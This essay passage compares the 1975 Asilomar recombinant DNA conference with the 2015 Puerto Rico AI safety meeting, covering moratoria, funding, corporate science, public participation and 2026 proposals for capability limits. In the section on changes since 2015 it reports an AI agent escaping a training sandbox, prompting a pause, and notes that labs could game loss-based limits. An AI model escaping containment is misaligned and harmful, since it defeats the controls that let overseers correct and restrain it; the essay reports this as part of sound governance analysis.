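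Puerto Rico did better than Asilomar in choosing what to discuss. The 1975 organizers excluded biological weapons and human genetic engineering from the agenda, and *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) compares that exclusion to the removal of "red lines" from a European expert group's ethics guidelines for AI. FLI put military systems on the program and invited people from outside the field to discuss them. Six months later, it published a separate open letter, signed by more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers, that called for a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The letter proposed a limit on only one use of AI, and governments would have had to impose it.

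Because its agenda was broader, the Puerto Rico conference had less time for each topic than Asilomar. The biologists had spent almost four days on one technique, while FLI scheduled fifteen hours of formal sessions for everything from unemployment to superintelligence, with no time set aside for drafting rules.

The two meetings also differed in how far funders could enforce safety. The NIH paid for the experiments that the biologists wanted to restrict, so it could make safety a condition of its grants. FLI paid for safety research. It could require its grantees to report once a year and keep overhead costs below 15 percent, but it could not impose conditions on a company such as Google, which could build more powerful systems with its own money.

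### Whether Puerto Rico was an "Asilomar"

In *On Asilomars*, an April 2015 Stanford Law School blog post, Hank Greely, a law professor who directed Stanford's Center for Law and the Biosciences, defined an "Asilomar" as a process in which scientists call for a moratorium on their own research until a meeting is held to sort out the issues.

Greely then applied the definition to other cases. He thought human cloning might count as a "partial Asilomar", because scientists in the field almost universally denounced it but neither formally called for a moratorium nor held a meeting to define the issues. In October 2014 the US government had suspended funding for certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous, pending further study. Greely called this moratorium only a "kind of" Asilomar because officials had imposed it from above.

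The Puerto Rico conference does not meet the definition. Nobody had called for a moratorium, and the participants did not meet to decide whether work should resume. Of the five steps in the Asilomar model, the conference clearly matched only the third, a meeting of experts. The open letter was public, but it came after the meeting and was hardly a warning.

Greely did not apply his own test strictly, though. He counted a 2010 conference on geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) as a second Asilomar, although as far as he could tell its final report had not expressly called for a moratorium. The nearly 200 experts who attended recommended such things as open research and public involvement. Puerto Rico looks much more like that meeting than like the one in 1975, but Greely did not mention Puerto Rico. The two topics he thought might be ripe for an Asilomar were editing the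 human germline and sending messages to extraterrestrials.

### The case for building a field first

Tegmark, one of the organizers, argued that research had to begin early because the problems were hard and crossed several disciplines. He reported that most of the AI researchers at the conference put the odds of human-level AI within their lifetimes above 50 percent. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, thought it was at least decades away, and possibly centuries. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) he still wanted to start at once, because the problems would get harder the longer people waited.

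The organizers also had to win over their colleagues. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the published form of the priorities, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) vigorously rejected the label "anti-AI", which people had applied to their agenda. A proposal to halt experiments would have made the label harder to dispute. GiveWell, one of the program's funders, saw some risk that attention to the subject would bring counterproductive regulation, although it expected the grants to make that less likely on balance.

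GiveWell also thought it was too early to know which lines of research would matter once AI became dangerous, so it welcomed a broad mix of projects. Ignorance alone is not a good reason to avoid rules, since the biologists wrote theirs largely on guesswork. But they could name the experiments that worried them, such as putting SV40 genes into *E. coli*. The 2015 letter identifies no equivalent experiment in AI, so it is hard to see what a moratorium would have covered. I think this is the strongest part of the organizers' case.

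The grants give some evidence on whether the approach worked. After a year and a half, Open Philanthropy reported that grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organized or joined 87 workshops. It also described a small step toward adoption by a public funder, in which an official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter. Russell pressed the foundation to use language similar to FLI's in one of its calls for proposals. That call invited researchers to work on safety, whereas the NIH guidelines had required them to follow safety rules.

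Open Philanthropy also had doubts. Many of the projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost. It had grown more worried that some applicants would relabel their existing work as safety research without changing it. GiveWell had already noticed that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners, and suspected that the small budgets had led some strong applicants from leading institutions to withdraw.

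## Whether the comparison holds: risks, money and the public

Katja Grace also tested the comparison in her 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Alexander Berger of GiveWell had told her why efforts to prepare for AI risk looked unpromising to him, and she drew on their conversation for six tests to apply to the biologists of 1975. If the biologists had succeeded despite the same handicaps, those handicaps would be a weaker reason to dismiss work on AI.

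### Grace's six tests

| Test | What Grace found for recombinant DNA | Compared with AI in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the danger | New organisms, though mutants and species carried between continents posed similar problems | AI risk was more novel |
| Low concern among scientists | Leading molecular biologists raised the alarm, though others of equal standing disagreed | Large gap |
| Complexity of the prediction | Judging the danger took several disciplines and much speculation | Close match |
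| Specificity of the solution | Most precautions were useless unless the danger was real, apart from better laboratory habits | Hard to compare |
| Little feedback | Nobody could undo the release of a dangerous germ | Close match |
| Action 15 or more years ahead | No sign of it | Largest gap |

The two cases were most alike in their complexity and scarce feedback. The biologists argued about gut bacteria, natural selection and hypothetical epidemics with hardly any data, and most of them probably lacked training in the relevant medical fields. They also could not safely learn by trial and error. Grace pointed out that people can sometimes get around this problem by measuring a precursor to the disaster. For example, they can't practice dealing with a halted ocean current, but they can track carbon dioxide if they know it might halt the current. She found no strong equivalent for recombinant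 DNA or AI.

The comparison was weakest on expert support and timing. Three of the five organizers in 1975 won Nobel Prizes, one of them later that year, whereas AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk in 2015. The biologists were also dealing with experiments they could already perform, and Baltimore told Grace that these kept them too busy to spend much time on dangers five or more years away. Most work on AI risk in 2015 concerned dangers at least 15 years away.

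A skeptic in 2015 could say that most experts were not worried about AI and that the danger was remote. The biologists never faced those conditions, so the 1975 conference doesn't show that people can succeed under them.

Grace concluded that the biologists at Asilomar achieved their immediate aims but probably averted no disaster, since there was hardly any danger. She could not settle whether they should have known this in 1975. One benefit was that newcomers to the field, whose handling of microbes had shocked more experienced colleagues, had to learn laboratory safety. The weakened bacteria would have helped less than expected, because they were hardier than their designers believed.

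She also asked how much the precautions would have achieved against a serious danger. Suppose organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month, and elaborate precautions halve the rate. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, there are six outbreaks a year instead of twelve, and half as much harm. If a single escape would wreck civilization, the expected wait for it grows only from one month to two. To make the expected wait a century, the precautions would have to cut the rate by a factor of 1,200.

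The 1975 rules were therefore a reasonable response to accidents that people could survive. Grace was unsure whether the biologists would have stopped a large part of their research if the risks had looked much worse. Many of them badly wanted to get back to work, and some believed that nobody should ever constrain science.

### What has changed since 2015

Both of the large gaps have narrowed. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that AI might advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) gives a slightly higher count and notes that senior executives of competing companies signed. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Grace's 2015 statement that AI researchers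 rarely lead on the subject is no longer true.

Some of the dangers have also become real. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that the statement followed an extensive security incident at OpenAI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models because an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, had escaped from a training sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. In the biologists' terms, this was a failure of containment. It also provided a kind of feedback that people did not have in 2015.

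The companies now use AI to build AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published the same month, estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Even so, such a rise makes it hard to believe that the danger is 15 years away.

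AI in 2026 therefore resembles recombinant DNA in 1975 more than AI in 2015 did. But Berg's committee had asked biologists to stop certain experiments immediately, while the AI employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown itself, although ABC7 reported in its headline that they had.

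### Company scientists

Berg doubted that the model he had helped create would work for every field. In a 2008 *Nature* essay, he still credited the conference with opening an exceptional era for science and for public discussion of science policy. But he advised that, for new technologies, scientists at publicly funded institutions should find common cause with the public as early as possible. Once corporate scientists dominated the research, he warned, "it will simply be too late". *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) quotes this warning in its criticism of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* also draws on Berg's essay, and notes that most gene splicers in the 1970s worked for public institutions, while most AI scientists work for private companies.

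The biologists were less detached from commerce than this contrast suggests. Researchers from Merck, General Electric and Searle attended the 1975 conference, according to Cobb (2025) in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. A few weeks before it, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly applied for a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had become public before or during the meeting, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich quickly.

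Companies also behaved better afterwards than many people expected. Grace found that they followed the NIH guidelines more rigorously than most academic organizations, although they were not required to. They had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety. But this only partly answers Berg, because publicly funded scientists had already written the rules that the companies adopted. The astronomer Martin Rees suspected that a similar voluntary agreement would be harder to reach today, because fields are larger and competition is fiercer.

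In January 2015 AI was already moving toward the situation Berg described, as Google's large presence in Puerto Rico showed. In *Perils of Artificial Intelligence*, a post for a group that monitors genetic technologies, Shanks (2015) counted more than 50 people from Google who had signed the open letter. He complained that companies were making money from personal data while theorists discussed the issues in the abstract.

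DeepMind would have had little reason to follow a research agenda that outsiders had drawn up without it, so the presence of company researchers does not show that they captured the meeting. But the Puerto Rico conference did not test whether Google would accept a limit that hurt its business.

The exchange among AI companies in November and December 2026 is a better test. Pachocki proposed that each lab adopt common limits on its models and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so better models score lower. The model assigns a probability *p* to each word or piece of a word in turn, and its loss is the average of −ln *p* over the text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct word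 a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as though it were guessing among ten equally likely words.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him admitting that this showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, though he thought the drawback was acceptable. On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin noted that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that did not.

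Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to collaborate. He also listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit:

- It misses much of what makes a model capable, since it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.
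- Labs could easily game it.
- It would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

The OpenAI proposal follows the same logic as the 1975 containment levels, which required more protection as the estimated risk rose. The chief scientists of two rival companies also published figures that labs rarely share, which counts somewhat against Berg. But the biologists had a workable measure and a funder to enforce the rules, while the AI companies haven't agreed on a measure and no outside body can penalize them. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to verify its safety practices, but this would not help with enforcement.

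NPR asked in October 2026 whether AI leaders could follow the gene scientists' example. *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain, 2026) described the obstacle as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. OpenAI reported that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". On this evidence, Berg was largely right about voluntary rules. He may have been too pessimistic about public ones, since company scientists are now asking a government for help.

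### Who defines the question

Other critics, three of them scholars of science and politics whose views Blue and Hogan describe, object to the Asilomar model even where publicly funded scientists run it. Ben Hurlbut argues that the model gets democracy wrong because technology should be shaped by a shared idea of the public good, not only by the people who stand to profit from it. He and Sheila Jasanoff want new global institutions to bring a wider range of views into decisions about technologies such as gene editing. Shobita Parthasarathy considers Asilomar a politically dangerous model because it let so few kinds of people discuss so few issues.

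Critics of Asilomar complain mainly about who chose the question. In 1975 the participants asked what kind of laboratory a scientist would need to put SV40 genes into bacteria, but not what the technique was for or who would own the results. Once the question was about containment, only people who understood containment could answer it. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who wrote that the organizers had defined the issue as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means".

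Blue and Hogan apply this criticism to FLI's 2017 conference and the principles it produced. They accuse FLI of leaving the public out, strengthening industry's control over AI policy, and promoting longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a moral priority. They put the conference's attendance at over 1,000, which is probably a mistake for over 100, because they also describe it as an invitation-only workshop, and 1,000 is closer to the number of people who signed the principles afterwards. The smaller figure would strengthen their complaint about exclusion.

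That complaint applies at least as well to Puerto Rico, where FLI also chose the participants and kept reporters out. The point about industry also applies to the 2015 meeting, given Google's role and the private money behind the event. The charge of longtermism only partly fits. Superintelligence and human-level AI took up much of the program, but so did jobs, law and weapons, and Shanks thought the research priorities did "a fair job of listing the issues", including privacy. Blue and Hogan's objections to the vague wording of the 2017 principles do not apply, because the 2015 meeting adopted no principles.

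Defenders of the Asilomar model first cite its speed. The biologists wrote rules within months of their public warning, and a broad public debate would have taken longer. This is a good argument for the 1975 conference but a weak one for Puerto Rico, where no deadline forced the organizers to leave anyone out.

Expertise is a more complicated defense. Few outsiders in 1975 could have judged whether a plasmid would spread, but the scientists who had that knowledge also had a stake in the research, and they judged their own work too kindly. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that colleagues considered their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Robert Pollack, who had telephoned Berg to object to the SV40 experiment, told Grace that he would probably have rationalized his worries away if his own research had been at stake.

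Rules written by scientists were also easier to change than a law would have been. The NIH relaxed its guidelines early on and kept revising them, nearly 30 times in all. Such rules can also be tightened, but the Puerto Rico conference produced no rules to adjust.

Berg believed openness had earned the biologists public trust. He told Grace that the reporters kept Asilomar from seeming like "a secretive meeting of scientists" whose conclusions everyone else had to accept. FLI closed its Puerto Rico meeting to the press, so it can't use this defense.

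Public involvement did not always make decisions unworkable. After Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted recombinant DNA research, it set up a review board of mostly non-scientists to oversee the work. Sundaram rejects the choice between leaving scientists alone and regulating them from above. She treats self-governance as one tool among many, and groups the Puerto Rico conference with other actions by AI researchers, such as open letters and ethics requirements for conference papers.

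Berg and Baltimore thought their conference had succeeded because they restricted it to scientific questions. They doubted the format would suit disputes such as the one over stem cells, where people disagree about values. By that standard, the format suits only part of what FLI discussed in San Juan. Researchers can investigate whether a system meets its specification, but they have no special authority over how a society should share the gains from automation.

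### The reunions of 2000 and 2025

Some of the 1975 organizers later shared these doubts. In 2000 the lawyer and medical ethicist Alexander Capron organized an anniversary meeting for many of them, together with philosophers, historians, legal scholars and officials. According to Blue and Hogan, they agreed that the original model no longer fit. Opinion on biotechnology had become too polarized for consensus, and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. The fight over genetically modified food had also shown that assurances about containment did not settle people's ethical and economic objections. Russo wrote in *Reconsidering Asilomar* that regulating biotechnology had not become any easier in 25 years.

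The participants wanted future meetings to include more kinds of people. In 2015, the same year as the Puerto Rico conference, Berg helped organize a meeting on human germline editing that included bioethicists and legal experts. This broader discussion did not prevent the Chinese scientist He Jiankui from editing human embryos three years later.

The historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy led the 50th-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. It brought together about 300 people from six continents, including policymakers, activists, artists and members of Indigenous populations. Clark (2025) reports in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that Campos opened the meeting by describing three ways people remember the 1975 conference: as responsible self-governance, as a needless disruption of science, and as an elitist attempt to escape regulation.

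The participants represented so many interests that they could not agree on a single text. Instead, they wrote nearly 30 statements, called entreaties, and published any that about 10 percent of them supported. FLI had required 90 percent support for its 2017 principles. Twenty-seven entreaties passed, and the most detailed one concerned AI in biotechnology. The meeting suggests that involving a wider range of people makes it harder to agree on firm rules, at least in four days, though critics such as Hurlbut would not regard quick agreement as the aim.

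The 2025 Asilomar conference had a broader guest list, but it drew criticism too. Bossu (2025), in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*, written for a French group critical of genetically modified organisms, objected that the organizers had still selected the participants and that nobody had suggested a moratorium. Cobb, who took part, defended the entreaties as the start of an argument. He thought people had to debate whether to develop a technology before it was commercialized, and that it was too late to do this for AI. A decade earlier, the Puerto Rico organizers scheduled a session on whether and when people would build human-level AI, but did not schedule one on whether people should build it.
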